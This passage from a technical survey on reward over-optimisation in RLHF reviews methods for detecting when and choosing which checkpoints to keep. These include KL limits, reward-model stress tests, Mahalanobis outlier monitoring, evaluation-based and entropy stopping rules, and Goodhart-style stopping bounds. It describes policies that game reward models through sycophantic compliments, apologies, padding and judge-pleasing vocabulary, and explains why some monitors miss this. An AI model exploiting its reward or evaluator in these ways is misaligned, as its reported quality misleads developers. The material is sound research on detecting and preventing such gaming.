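An average can hide such a tail. If 95 of 100 responses still score 1 and the other five jump from 1 to 5, the mean is 1.2, the same as if every response had risen from 1 to 1.2. A histogram of the scores, which the program has already computed, distinguishes the two cases. A tail may be a sign of over-optimisation, or the policy may really have solved a few prompts that it used to fail. Someone has to read the responses in the tail to find out which.

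Zheng and colleagues argue that different prompts have different upper limits on reward, so the best model should come before the collapse. If so, the collapse sets a latest time for the best checkpoint but doesn't show how much earlier it came. True quality can decline gradually long before a few patterns dominate the responses, as it did in the rubric experiments of Yang and colleagues, so the last checkpoint before the tail appears may come well after the best one.

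### What the KL divergence misses

A policy can be over-optimised even when its KL divergence from the reference model is small. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a policy can exploit a feature such as a sycophantic tone with very little divergence. If the reference model opens one response in twenty with a compliment to the user, a policy that always does so but otherwise writes exactly as before has a divergence of only log 20, or about 3 nats. The over-optimised summarisation runs of Huang and colleagues reached 50 and 85 nats.

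*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) goes further and argues that the reward and KL curves together give no signal of over-optimisation, because the reward rises and the divergence stays within its limit, as intended. This is too strong as a general rule, since the divergence changed noticeably in Zheng and colleagues' failed runs. But it holds for simple exploits like the compliments. It also holds when a controller adjusts η to keep the divergence at a target, which flattens the curve that might have given a warning.

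Developers can also test the reward model during training. The survey describes evaluator stress tests, which make controlled changes to the policy's outputs and measure how the score changes. If adding an empty compliment raises the score, the reward model is sensitive to something it should ignore. Such tests can find a weakness before the policy has fully exploited it, but only if someone thinks to test for it.

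*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed. Counting apologies would have been a simple way to detect the problem, but only for someone who already knew to look for them. The paper also looks for a more general sign in the policy's hidden states, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. Eight over-optimised responses had clearly different hidden states from eight normal ones. However, the hidden states for the same response also changed a great deal between training steps, so a detector would have to separate over-optimisation from the ordinary effects of training.

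### Outliers in the reward model's representation

One way around this is to measure responses with a network that stays fixed while the policy trains. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a reward model called InfoRM for this purpose. Its encoder compresses each prompt and response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers, and a small second network turns the vector into a reward. Training maximises

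I(S; Y) − b · I(X; S | Y)

where X is the text, S the vector and Y the human preference. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favours vectors that predict the preference, and the second penalises any other information about the text that the vector retains. The weight b, which they set to 0.1, controls the compression.

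Miao and colleagues trained four policies with seven or eight billion parameters and compared their responses with the starting models' responses on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled the responses that showed reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in the proxy. In InfoRM's vector space, the hacked responses were far from the starting model's responses, while the normal ones were close.

They summarise this in a statistic called the Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP. The first step is to encode a set of responses from the starting model and compute the mean m and covariance matrix C of their vectors. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a policy response with vector s is then

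D² = (s − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m)

This measures distance relative to the normal spread in each direction. If two uncorrelated directions have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a shift of 2 units counts as a distance of 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second.

If the starting model's vectors follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the vector has numbers. This gives each response a p-value, the probability that a response from the starting model would have a D² at least as large. MOP is the share of the policy's responses with a p-value below 0.01. For vectors of 128 numbers, D² averages 128 for the starting model's responses, and the cut-off is about 168. If 300 of 1,000 policy responses exceed the cut-off, MOP is 30%, compared with about 1% for the starting model.

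The 1% is only approximate because Miao and colleagues discard extreme responses from the starting model before estimating C, so that the rest fit a normal distribution better. A jump in MOP during a run is therefore more informative than its level. In their runs, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply when the outliers appeared. It detects over-optimisation that is already under way, and is less useful for predicting it.

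### What stopping by MOP achieved

Miao and colleagues trained Llama2-7B against an ordinary reward model without a KL penalty and used MOP to decide when to stop. On AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful prompts, the stopped policy had a much higher win rate than the policy from the full run. It also beat a policy trained with a KL penalty, whose coefficient they had tuned by hand among eight values from 0.0001 to 1.

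They attribute the second result to the penalty restricting what the policy can learn. But in the sweep by Gao and colleagues, runs with and without a penalty followed the same curve of true quality against divergence, so a well-tuned penalty should have done about as well as a well-chosen stopping point. The eight coefficients may have been too far apart to include the best one. The two experiments also used different models and measures of quality.

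GPT-4 was the only judge of quality here. The same version decided which responses won and which counted as hacked, so any flaw it misses affects both results. Its labelling instructions covered only severe repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question, with no category for fluent answers containing invented facts. The stopping experiment is not circular, because MOP doesn't use these labels, but it shows only that GPT-4 judged the stopped policy's responses to be better.

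MOP can also mislead because it measures how unusual responses are, not how bad they are. A policy that learned a much better way of answering might also move away from the starting model's responses. MOP would also miss an exploit that the encoder maps to the same region as those responses. This could easily happen if the human preferences were biased, because InfoRM learns to keep whatever information predicts them.

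The method depends on InfoRM, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. A developer who trains against an ordinary reward model would therefore need to train an InfoRM as well to monitor the run this way. Even in InfoRM's representation, plain Euclidean distance separated hacked responses from the others poorly.

Policies trained against InfoRM wrote substantially shorter responses than those trained against the ordinary reward model. GPT-4 preferred the shorter responses, so much of the extra length under the ordinary model was evidently padding.

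### Repeated outside evaluation

The most direct way to detect over-optimisation is to evaluate the policy periodically with a measure not used in training. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, used this idea to build a stopping rule for shared computing clusters. EvalStop records each job's score on such a measure at regular points during training. If the score falls twice in a row, EvalStop ends the job, keeps the best checkpoint and frees the processors for other users.

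The evidence for EvalStop comes entirely from simulations, in which Zhang and colleagues generated every curve from formulas and trained no language models. They ran five simulations of 200 jobs each, about 80% of them reinforcement learning and the rest other kinds of fine-tuning. They designed 60% of the reinforcement-learning jobs to over-optimise, with a score that peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the other 40%, the score rose to the end, apart from random noise. The stopping rules had no access to information about which jobs were designed to over-optimise.

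| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalStop (two declines in a row) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every reinforcement-learning job halfway | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

Precision is the share of stopped jobs that were over-optimising, and recall is the share of over-optimising jobs that the rule stopped. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy jobs that the rule stopped. The healthy jobs seem to include other kinds of fine-tuning, because the rule in the last row, which stops every reinforcement-learning job, would otherwise have a false-positive rate of 100%. EvalStop's rate works out at a little over 2% if only healthy reinforcement-learning jobs are counted.

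The training loss was a poor warning signal because the simulated loss levelled off at about the same time in healthy and over-optimising runs. Zhang and colleagues built this behaviour into the simulator, so the comparison illustrates the problem but can't show how often it occurs in real runs.

EvalStop saved more computing time when evaluations were more frequent, because declines in quality showed up sooner. It saved 24.1% of the planned computing time with an evaluation after every 5% of a job's progress, 9.9% at the default interval of 15%, and only 0.7% at an interval of 30%. For example, if quality peaks at 65% of the run, evaluations every 5% can reveal two declines by the 75% mark. At intervals of 15%, the second decline appears at 90%, when the job is nearly over. At intervals of 30%, the last two evaluations are at 60% and 90%, so the run ends before a second decline can appear.

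Noise in the evaluation makes the rule less reliable. Where quality fell after its peak, it fell by 0.10 to 0.30 on the simulator's scale. When the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 0.05, the rule's precision was 91.3% and its recall was 88.9%. At a standard deviation of 0.12, precision dropped to 81.1% and recall to 69.6%.

Real runs often reach a plateau, but the simulation didn't include this case because its healthy scores always kept rising. If quality is level and scores differ only by independent noise, any three successive scores have a 1/6 probability of being in descending order. The chance of at least one such decline is about 52% in six evaluations and 97% in twenty. Frequent evaluation therefore brings more false alarms as well as earlier detection. Stopping on a false alarm during a plateau loses little quality, since further training wasn't helping, but the alarm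 isn't evidence of over-optimisation.

Larger evaluations reduce the noise. Verma describes a ranking of models that changed when the evaluation grew from 36 samples to 500. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 questions and 2.2 with 500, so two declines of a few points on the smaller test are weak evidence that the model has got worse.

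### Threshold rules for sudden changes

Collapse can unfold within a few steps, too fast for an evaluation every few hundred steps. Automatic rules for it usually rely on curves that training produces anyway. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, stop a run if any of these conditions holds for five steps in a row:

- The KL divergence rises by more than 15% per step.
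- The training reward falls by more than 10% per step.
- The training reward is zero.

These conditions are extreme, since five rises of 15% double the divergence and five falls of 10% remove 41% of the reward. Chen and colleagues chose strict thresholds to avoid stopping promising runs.

They used the rules to abandon bad settings during a search over learning rates, clipping limits and other hyperparameters with GRPO, not to choose a checkpoint. They ran most trials on models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, then applied the best settings to a larger one. With a 48-hour budget, the search produced a seven-billion-parameter model with 88.17% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 86.35% without the stopping rules. The gain probably came from having time to try more settings. It doesn't show that the rules stop a run at the right moment, and a false alarm in such a search wastes only one trial.

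Percentage rules can give false alarms early in a run and miss abnormal rises later. When the divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, as in the unpenalised runs of Gao and colleagues, it rises by more than 15% per step for about the first 13 steps. An ordinary run would therefore cross the 15% threshold almost at once, unless the developer waited before applying the rule. By step 500 the normal rise is about 0.4% per step, so a rise of 5%, more than ten times the usual rate, would not trigger a warning.

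The reward rule depends on where the reward scale has its zero. A fall from 1.0 to 0.9 is a fall of 10%, but if the reward model adds 9 to every score, the same change is only 1%. The rule therefore suits rewards with a natural zero, such as the share of correct answers, better than reward-model scores. It can also miss an abrupt collapse. In one of the GRPO runs described earlier, the reward fell from 0.567 to 0.199 in two steps, and the rule would never have fired if the reward had then stayed at 0.199.

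### Entropy as an earlier sign

Entropy, the policy's average uncertainty about its next token, sometimes changes before the reward does. It equals the average log-perplexity per token on the policy's own text, so it falls as the policy becomes repetitive. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) uses entropy to predict collapse in agents trained with GRPO and an extra reward for accurate predictions. Its rule gives a warning when entropy has declined, the prediction score is at least 0.95, and the length is at least 95% of its maximum.

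The rule's thresholds came from four runs that had collapsed. It then detected three other collapses 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. A warning 13 steps ahead is useful only if the program saves checkpoints often or stops automatically. Three successes are weak evidence that the rule is reliable, because a rule that detects only 37% of collapses would detect three out of three about 5% of the time. Because one of its conditions is the prediction score, the rule doesn't transfer directly to ordinary PPO.

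Model size did not predict when a model would collapse. In the same study, the 1.7-billion-parameter model collapsed at step 30, the 8-billion one at step 65 and the 4-billion one at step 85. The expected order was from smallest to largest.

Entropy can also fall in a healthy run, because a policy becomes more certain as it learns the right answers. Verma, who saw a search agent's entropy collapse at step 30, recommends checking entropy together with the spread of rewards and the length of responses. In PPO, the critic's loss may also be a warning sign, since it rose before or during the collapses that Lin and colleagues observed.

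### Reading the signals together

When the reward rises and an outside evaluation falls, Verma first plots each reward component separately and examines what the policy is doing. The table applies the same approach to other combinations of signals.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Other possible causes | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward up, outside evaluation down | Over-optimisation | Noise in the evaluation, or a judge with errors of its own | Repeat the evaluation with more prompts and read the highest-scoring responses |
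| Proxy reward and outside evaluation both down | Collapse | Harder training prompts together with a noisy evaluation | Score both on fixed prompts, then look at entropy, the critic's loss and the probability ratios |
| Proxy reward flat, KL divergence rising | Updates that move the policy without improving the reward, which may lead to collapse | Longer responses, if the divergence is a sum over tokens | Divide the divergence by length, run an outside evaluation and consider a lower learning rate |
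| Length rising sharply | A reward model that favours long answers | A task that needs longer reasoning | Compare quality at similar lengths and count responses that reach the length limit |
| Length falling sharply | Refusals, unfinished answers or empty responses that still earn a formatting reward | Less padding | Read the shortest responses and plot the formatting reward separately |

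## Can a stopping point be justified without access to the true reward?

A run's proxy rewards don't show when the true reward starts to fall. In the earlier three-response example, the proxy gives the rare response C a score of 3, while its true reward is −2. Suppose instead that C's true reward is also 3. Training uses only the proxy reward, so with the same random seed it produces the same checkpoints, reward curve and KL divergences in both cases. But the true reward soon peaks and falls in the original case, while in the new one it rises to the end. A rule that uses only the reward curve and KL divergences must stop at the same step in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

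A stopping rule therefore needs either an assumption about the proxy's errors or evidence from outside the proxy. A KL budget based on the amount of preference data assumes a statistical model of those errors, and stopping at a jump in MOP, as Miao and colleagues did, assumes that unusual responses are bad. Developers can't avoid the problem by designing a proxy that is always safe to maximise. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues (2022) that only the true reward, up to scaling, has this property.

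### Policies as points in a polytope

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) assume a limit on how far the proxy and true rewards can disagree, and use it to derive a stopping rule that never lets the true reward fall.

They study decision problems with a finite number of states and actions. For each state and action, they count how often a policy takes that action in that state, with later steps weighted less. These counts form a vector ω, the policy's occupancy measure. A reward function is also a vector, r, with one number for each state and action. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of the products:

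J(π) = ω · r

The occupancy measures of all policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to policies that never choose at random. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and the best policy is the corner farthest in that direction. The angle between two rewards' directions, after removing any components that no policy can affect, measures how much the rewards disagree. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

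Suppose there are two equally common prompts, each with a short and a long answer. Let x and y be the probabilities of giving the long answer to the first and second prompts, so that every policy is a point (x, y) in a square. The proxy scores the long answer 2 points higher than the short one on the first prompt and 1 point higher on the second. The true reward scores it 2 points higher on the first prompt but 1 point lower on the second. Leaving out constants, the proxy reward is 2x + y and the true reward is 2x − y. They increase fastest in the directions (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are about 53° apart.

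Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow roughly the path of steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. From the centre of the square, the path has two straight segments:

| Point on the path | x | y | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Path reaches the edge | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
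| Path reaches the corner | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Inside the square, the path follows the proxy's direction, so any true reward whose direction is less than 90° from the proxy's also rises. At the edge, the policy always gives the long answer to the first prompt, and x can't grow further. The policy can then increase the proxy reward only by giving more long answers to the second prompt, which lowers the true reward.

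In larger problems, the path meets one face of the polytope after another. Each time, it turns further from the proxy's direction, so it is more likely to move against the true reward. True quality therefore tends to fall late in training, but sometimes it doesn't fall at all, because the path may still be less than 90° from the true reward's direction after a turn.

### The stopping rule

Let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and true rewards. The rule is to stop at the first policy π_i for which the next step satisfies

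[J(π_{i+1}) − J(π_i)] / ‖ω_{i+1} − ω_i‖ < sin(θ) ‖r‖

The left-hand side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved. It can't exceed ‖r‖, the length of the proxy vector, and it equals ‖r‖ when the path runs straight along the proxy's direction.

To see why the rule works, let φ be the angle between the next step and the proxy's direction, so that the left-hand side is ‖r‖ cos φ. A true reward within θ of the proxy makes an angle of at most φ + θ with the step, and the step lowers that reward only if the angle between them exceeds 90°. The step is therefore safe when φ + θ ≤ 90°, or equivalently when cos φ ≥ sin θ. If φ + θ is larger, the step would lower at least one possible true reward, so the rule stops training before that step.

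In the square, cos φ is 1 on the first segment and about 0.45 on the second. With θ = 53°, sin θ is 0.8, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the true reward peaks. If the developer knew that θ was at most 26°, the rule would use sin 26° = 0.44 and training would continue to the corner. Continuing would be correct, because any true reward that close to the proxy is higher for long answers to both prompts.

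The developer therefore needs the occupancy measures and an upper bound on the angle. Training stops sooner than necessary if the bound is too high, and the true reward can fall as far as it would without the rule if the bound is too low. The guarantee doesn't require steepest ascent, although the rule may stop at a poor point on an irregular path. The inequality in the paper's pseudocode appears to be reversed, so implementations should use the one above.

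### How much reward the rule gives up

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule on grid worlds, a cliff-walking task, randomly generated problems with up to 512 states, and decision trees. For each problem they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended it with the other in varying proportions to create proxies. They computed the policies directly at increasing levels of optimisation, without training a neural network. In 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, the true reward peaked and then fell, but it never fell when they applied the rule.

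The 19.3% depends on this mixture of problems and proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often reward models cause over-optimisation. The cost of stopping too soon also varied greatly between problems. The ranges in this table cover two ways of controlling the level of optimisation:

| Environment | Mean true reward lost | Median true reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random problems | 10% | 0.1% |
| Decision trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
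| Grid worlds | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grid worlds with a rewarded path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Cliff walking | 44% | 42–44% |

In the four-fifths of cases where the true reward did not fall, stopping early could not raise it. Even where it fell, stopping early often lost more reward than it saved. With the true reward scaled from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, a line fitted to these cases puts the average loss from stopping early at 0.39 minus 1.86 times the size of the fall. By this estimate, stopping early raised the true reward on average only when the fall exceeded about 0.21. The line explains only 23% of the variation, so individual cases differed widely.

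The losses are large because the rule stops training as soon as one possible true reward would fall, even if most others would still rise. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall in the true reward is essential.

### Obstacles for language models

A language model has far too many states for an exact calculation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token responses, and ω must have an entry for each. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating occupancy measures from samples, but warn that this may take a lot of computation and give noisy results.

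The angle θ between the reward model and the true reward is a further problem because it weights every possible state equally, and nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish. A reward model's scores for gibberish are largely arbitrary, and random directions in a space with so many dimensions are almost perpendicular. The angle is therefore probably close to 90°, even if the two rewards agree well on fluent text. With sin θ near 1, the rule stops at the first turn in the path. A pretrained model already gives almost no probability to most continuations, so training starts very close to the boundary and would have to stop almost at once.

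The rule also needs a bound on the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating this bound from expert judgements of the true reward, so the rule still depends on outside evidence. They also sketch a procedure in which training pauses whenever the rule applies, the developer collects feedback to improve the proxy, and training resumes. They prove that this reaches the best policy if the feedback eventually removes all the proxy's error.

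### Evidence collected before training

Laidlaw and colleagues make an assumption that is easier to check. They require only that the proxy and true rewards correlate on the behaviour of the starting policy, which leaves the proxy free to be badly wrong about gibberish. Let c be this correlation, and let G be the policy's gain in average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations of the starting policy's scores. The gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is then at least

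[G − √((1 − c²) χ²)] / c

Here χ² is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the starting policy's responses, another measure of how far the policy has moved. The bound comes from splitting the standardised proxy score into c times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with weight √(1 − c²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average remainder by at most √χ². Subtracting this maximum, multiplied by its weight, from G leaves the part of the gain that must come from the true reward.

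Laidlaw and colleagues use the bound to design a training penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on their work, gives the penalty's strength as √(1 − c²) times the standard deviation of the proxy scores. A developer could also use the bound as a stopping rule by keeping the policy with the highest guaranteed gain.

Best-of-n sampling shows how cautious this would be. For continuous scores, χ² equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the proxy scores follow a normal distribution and the correlation c is 0.8, the guaranteed gain peaks at 0.45 standard deviations when n = 5, where the KL divergence is 0.8 nats. From n = 22, or about 2.1 nats, the bound no longer guarantees any gain. True quality may well keep rising beyond that point, but a correlation of 0.8 isn't enough to establish this.

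Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, forecast the gain itself instead of a lower limit. They collect several human ratings for each item in a sample and estimate the two constants in

gain ≈ A√KL + B·KL

A depends on how closely the ratings follow the proxy scores, and B on whether that relationship strengthens or weakens as optimisation favours higher scores. They estimated the constants on 30% of the items in each dataset and tested them on the rest. The forecasts were more accurate than ones that used only the first term. However, they tested the forecasts only up to a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, and they warn that a negative B means slowing gains, not an eventual fall. In an experiment with actual DPO training, the gain was about half what the idealised calculation gave for the same divergence. The method can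 therefore help decide whether a proxy is worth optimising, but it doesn't locate the peak.

### Measuring where quality turns

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, found the turning point by measuring quality during trial runs. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two proxy rewards. One was METEOR, which measures overlap in words and phrasing with a reference reply. The other came from a classifier that checked whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. For the true reward, they substituted an average of six other automatic measures of wording and variety. They chose these measures because the average rose and then fell as training optimised the proxies, not because it matched human judgement.

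They ran PPO without a KL penalty ten times, five for each proxy, and recorded both proxy rewards and the evaluation score throughout. They then fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from the two proxy rewards. Its highest point, which they call the proxy point, was at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48. Finding each proxy's turning point separately gave different values, which worked less well as targets because the proxies are correlated.

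The most successful method then trained a new policy to stay as close as possible to the starting model while reaching these values:

minimise KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to METEOR = 0.23 and intent = 0.48

Training adjusts a separate weight for each proxy reward, raising it while the reward is below its target and lowering it once the reward is above. The weight can become negative, which pushes the reward back down. This replaces a single stopping time, which would be hard to choose when the two proxies stop being useful at different points. The constrained policies reached higher evaluation scores than ordinary PPO, whose fixed weights had also been tuned over ten runs. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, so the developer must locate fairly precisely where each proxy stops being useful.

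Moskovitz and colleagues evaluated the policy 20 times in each of ten runs, for a total of 200 evaluations. Five evaluations per run were enough to preserve the general shape of the surface and the region of its maximum. Even those 50 evaluations would require 25,000 human ratings if each covered 500 replies. They also tried a search that adjusts the targets during a single run and evaluates the policy at each new pair of targets. This greatly reduced the amount of training, but in one run the search missed a region of high quality because the policy passed through it between evaluations.

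The method assumes that a given pair of proxy rewards always corresponds to about the same true quality. That isn't guaranteed, because policies with equal proxy rewards can differ in quality, and the constrained runs follow a different path from the trial runs. The improved scores suggest the assumption held well enough for GPT-2 on this task. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a learned reward model, repeating the trial runs against a gold model and keeping the most conservative turning point. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods they tested need some access to the true objective.

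### Why a plateau in the proxy is not enough

It would be much cheaper to stop when the proxy reward levels off. But as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* argues, a plateau in the proxy reward is not evidence of a plateau in quality, which may already have been falling for some time. The same paper has a numerical example with five possible responses. The rarest has a starting probability of 0.5% and the highest proxy reward, 1.0, but a true reward of only 0.1. The optimal policies for different KL coefficients have these average rewards:

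| KL coefficient η | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Approaching 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

By the time the proxy reward levels off at 1.00, the policy is worse than when it started. The policy's quality can also change while the proxy reward stays flat. In the square with two prompts, the points (0.875, 1) and (1, 0.75) both have a proxy reward of 2.75, but their true rewards are 0.75 and 1.25.

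The paper also describes a real system in which a language model judged explanations of defects. A revised prompt raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. The paper concludes that a defensible stopping rule for prompt optimisation needs protected evidence, meaning evidence of quality that the optimiser can't adapt to. The same reasoning applies to PPO, because the proxy's errors matter in the same way whether optimisation changes the prompt or the weights.

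### Does repeated use spoil the evidence?

Evaluation data can influence a model that never trains on them, because developers use the scores to decide when to stop and what to try next. Suppose each score equals the policy's true average plus random noise with standard deviation s. If developers use the scores to choose among N policies, the earlier limit for the best of N draws applies, so the expected score of the chosen policy can exceed its true average by at most s√(2 log N).

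With 500 questions and s = 2.2 percentage points, choosing among 20 checkpoints from one run can inflate the score by at most about 5.5 points, and choosing among 200 by at most about 7.3. This limit grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, as long as the scores don't affect which checkpoints exist.

The limit grows much faster when each result shapes the next experiment. After k yes-or-no decisions, the developer could have ended up with any of 2ᵏ policies, so log N becomes k log 2. Twenty such decisions raise the limit to about 12 points, and 200 raise it to about 37. Ordinary tuning is unlikely to reach these worst cases, but they show why using an evaluation set to stop one run is much safer than tuning a whole research project on it.

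*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a way to reuse held-out data more times. A program compares each result on the training data with the corresponding result on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. Disagreements reveal more. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of disagreements the method can handle grows only with the square of the held-out set's size. An unrestricted search could soon exceed that number.

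These methods protect against chance, but not against an evaluator that makes the same mistake every time. New prompts don't help if the same judge scores them. A different judge may reveal the mistake, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out, unless it has the same bias. Zhang and colleagues' EvalStop simulations leave this problem out, because their evaluation scores differ from true quality only by random noise.

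Human judgements can be biased, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, so outside evidence is also a proxy for the true reward. Its advantage is that training has not optimised against it. Choosing between a few checkpoints gives little opportunity to exploit errors in this evidence, but a long search over settings can exploit them. A developer who uses one set of judgements to decide when to stop a run therefore needs a separate, unused set to measure the chosen model's quality, preferably with a different evaluator.

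## Which checkpoint should be kept, and how reliable is the choice?

When a run ends, the developer has a series of saved checkpoints and usually keeps one. The table compares the common rules for choosing it and the alternative of averaging the weights of several models.

| Rule | What it assumes | Under over-optimisation | Under collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | Training helps until the end | Keeps the most over-optimised policy | Keeps the collapsed policy |
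| Highest training reward | The proxy ranks policies correctly | Keeps a late policy that exploits the proxy | Avoids the collapse |
| Highest validation score | The validation measure tracks true quality | Works only if the measure doesn't share the proxy's errors | Avoids the collapse if the program saved a checkpoint before it |
| Fixed step or epoch | Every run peaks at about the same time | Stops too early or too late when the peak moves | Fails if the run collapsed before that step |
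| Best benchmark score | The benchmark measures what matters | Can find the peak, but the winning score is too high | Avoids the collapse |
| Averaged weights | Models between two good ones are also good | Undoes part of the drift | Can mix damaged weights into a sound model |

### How the common rules fail

Runs described earlier show several of these failures. The last checkpoint was nearly useless in Fakoor and colleagues' GRPO run with 8-bit sampling, where the reward collapsed soon after its peak. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward would have avoided that, but in Yang and colleagues' medical runs it would have kept a late checkpoint, long after the stronger grader's score had peaked. Choosing a fixed step doesn't transfer well between models either. With judges that wrote out their reasoning, Raychev and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter policy peaked in less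 than half as many steps as their four-billion-parameter one.

The training reward is also noisy, because each step uses different prompts. If a step has 64 responses and half are correct, its average has a standard error of at least 6 percentage points. Even if the policy never changed, the highest of 1,000 such averages would be about 20 points above the true average. Developers who use this rule therefore need to average the reward over many steps.

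A validation set removes much of this noise because every checkpoint answers the same questions. *PragReST* (2026), which used GRPO to train models to understand implied meaning, saved a checkpoint at every step. It scored them all on a fixed set of 100 examples for each type of task and kept the one with the highest accuracy. The set excluded training examples and was separate from the benchmarks used for the final results. But the same judge scored the validation examples and supplied the training reward. This method protects against memorised examples and lucky batches, but it would favour a policy that had learned to exploit the judge.

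Training reward can fail to rank checkpoints correctly even without a learned judge. In *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to balance on one leg. The reward levelled off, but the share of clean balances on validation motions swung widely between neighbouring checkpoints. The best checkpoint was neither the last nor the one with the highest reward. They chose it using 90 validation motions, and it balanced cleanly on 89 of 90 separate test motions.

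In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions. A planner used these predictions to land a simulated spacecraft. In several runs, the validation loss kept improving while the landings got much worse. An earlier version of the paper proposed a statistic for choosing checkpoints without test flights, because it had a correlation of −0.71 with landing scores in one run. In other runs the correlation ranged from −0.55 to +0.79, and Smolyanskiy and Shock withdrew the claim.

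They also screened 108 other summaries of the saved data, and none passed a test that corrected for the number tried. The best had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the outcome in the original runs, but −0.17 and −0.09 with two measures of the outcome in 12 new runs. A selection rule that worked on one training run may therefore not work on the next.

### Selecting by the hardest training questions

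Validation takes computing time. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, proposed a rule, UGCS, that needs only the training log. It scores each checkpoint as follows:

1. Take the questions from the last δ training steps before the checkpoint. With 8 questions per step and δ = 100, there are 800 questions, each with 8 sampled answers.
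2. Compute the average negative log-likelihood of each answer, −(1/T) Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ), where T is its number of tokens. This is the logarithm of the perplexity defined earlier. Average it over the 8 answers to each question.
3. Rank the questions by this average and keep the top p%, on which the model was least certain.
4. Average the rewards of all the answers to those questions.

UGCS selects the checkpoint with the highest score. It ranks questions by difficulty, using the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the model's answers. If those tokens have a typical probability of 0.9, the average is about 0.11. At a typical probability of 0.6 it is about 0.51, so UGCS treats that question as harder. The ranking changes during training, since a question that was hard at step 100 may be easy by step 900. Nguyen and colleagues argue that success on hard questions is better evidence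 of general ability than average success across all questions, which easy questions can dominate.

UGCS was tested on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and Falcon3-1B, which have about one billion parameters or fewer. Each model was trained with GRPO on three sets of mathematics problems, using three random seeds per set. Each run lasted 1,000 steps and saved ten checkpoints. The rival rules included choosing the last checkpoint, the one with the highest average training reward over the same window as UGCS, and the one with the highest reward on separate validation questions. For validation, each checkpoint answered as many questions as a training window contained, eight times each. The ten checkpoints together produced 64,000 answers, as many as the training run.

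UGCS was best or nearly tied for best in 20 of 36 comparisons, by their count. The table below averages their published accuracies, in per cent, over the nine combinations of model and training set.

| Rule | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest training reward | 38.3 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 19.6 |
| Highest validation reward | 38.2 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 19.8 |
| Last checkpoint | 37.6 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 20.4 |
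| UGCS | 39.1 | 6.7 | 10.5 | 23.1 |

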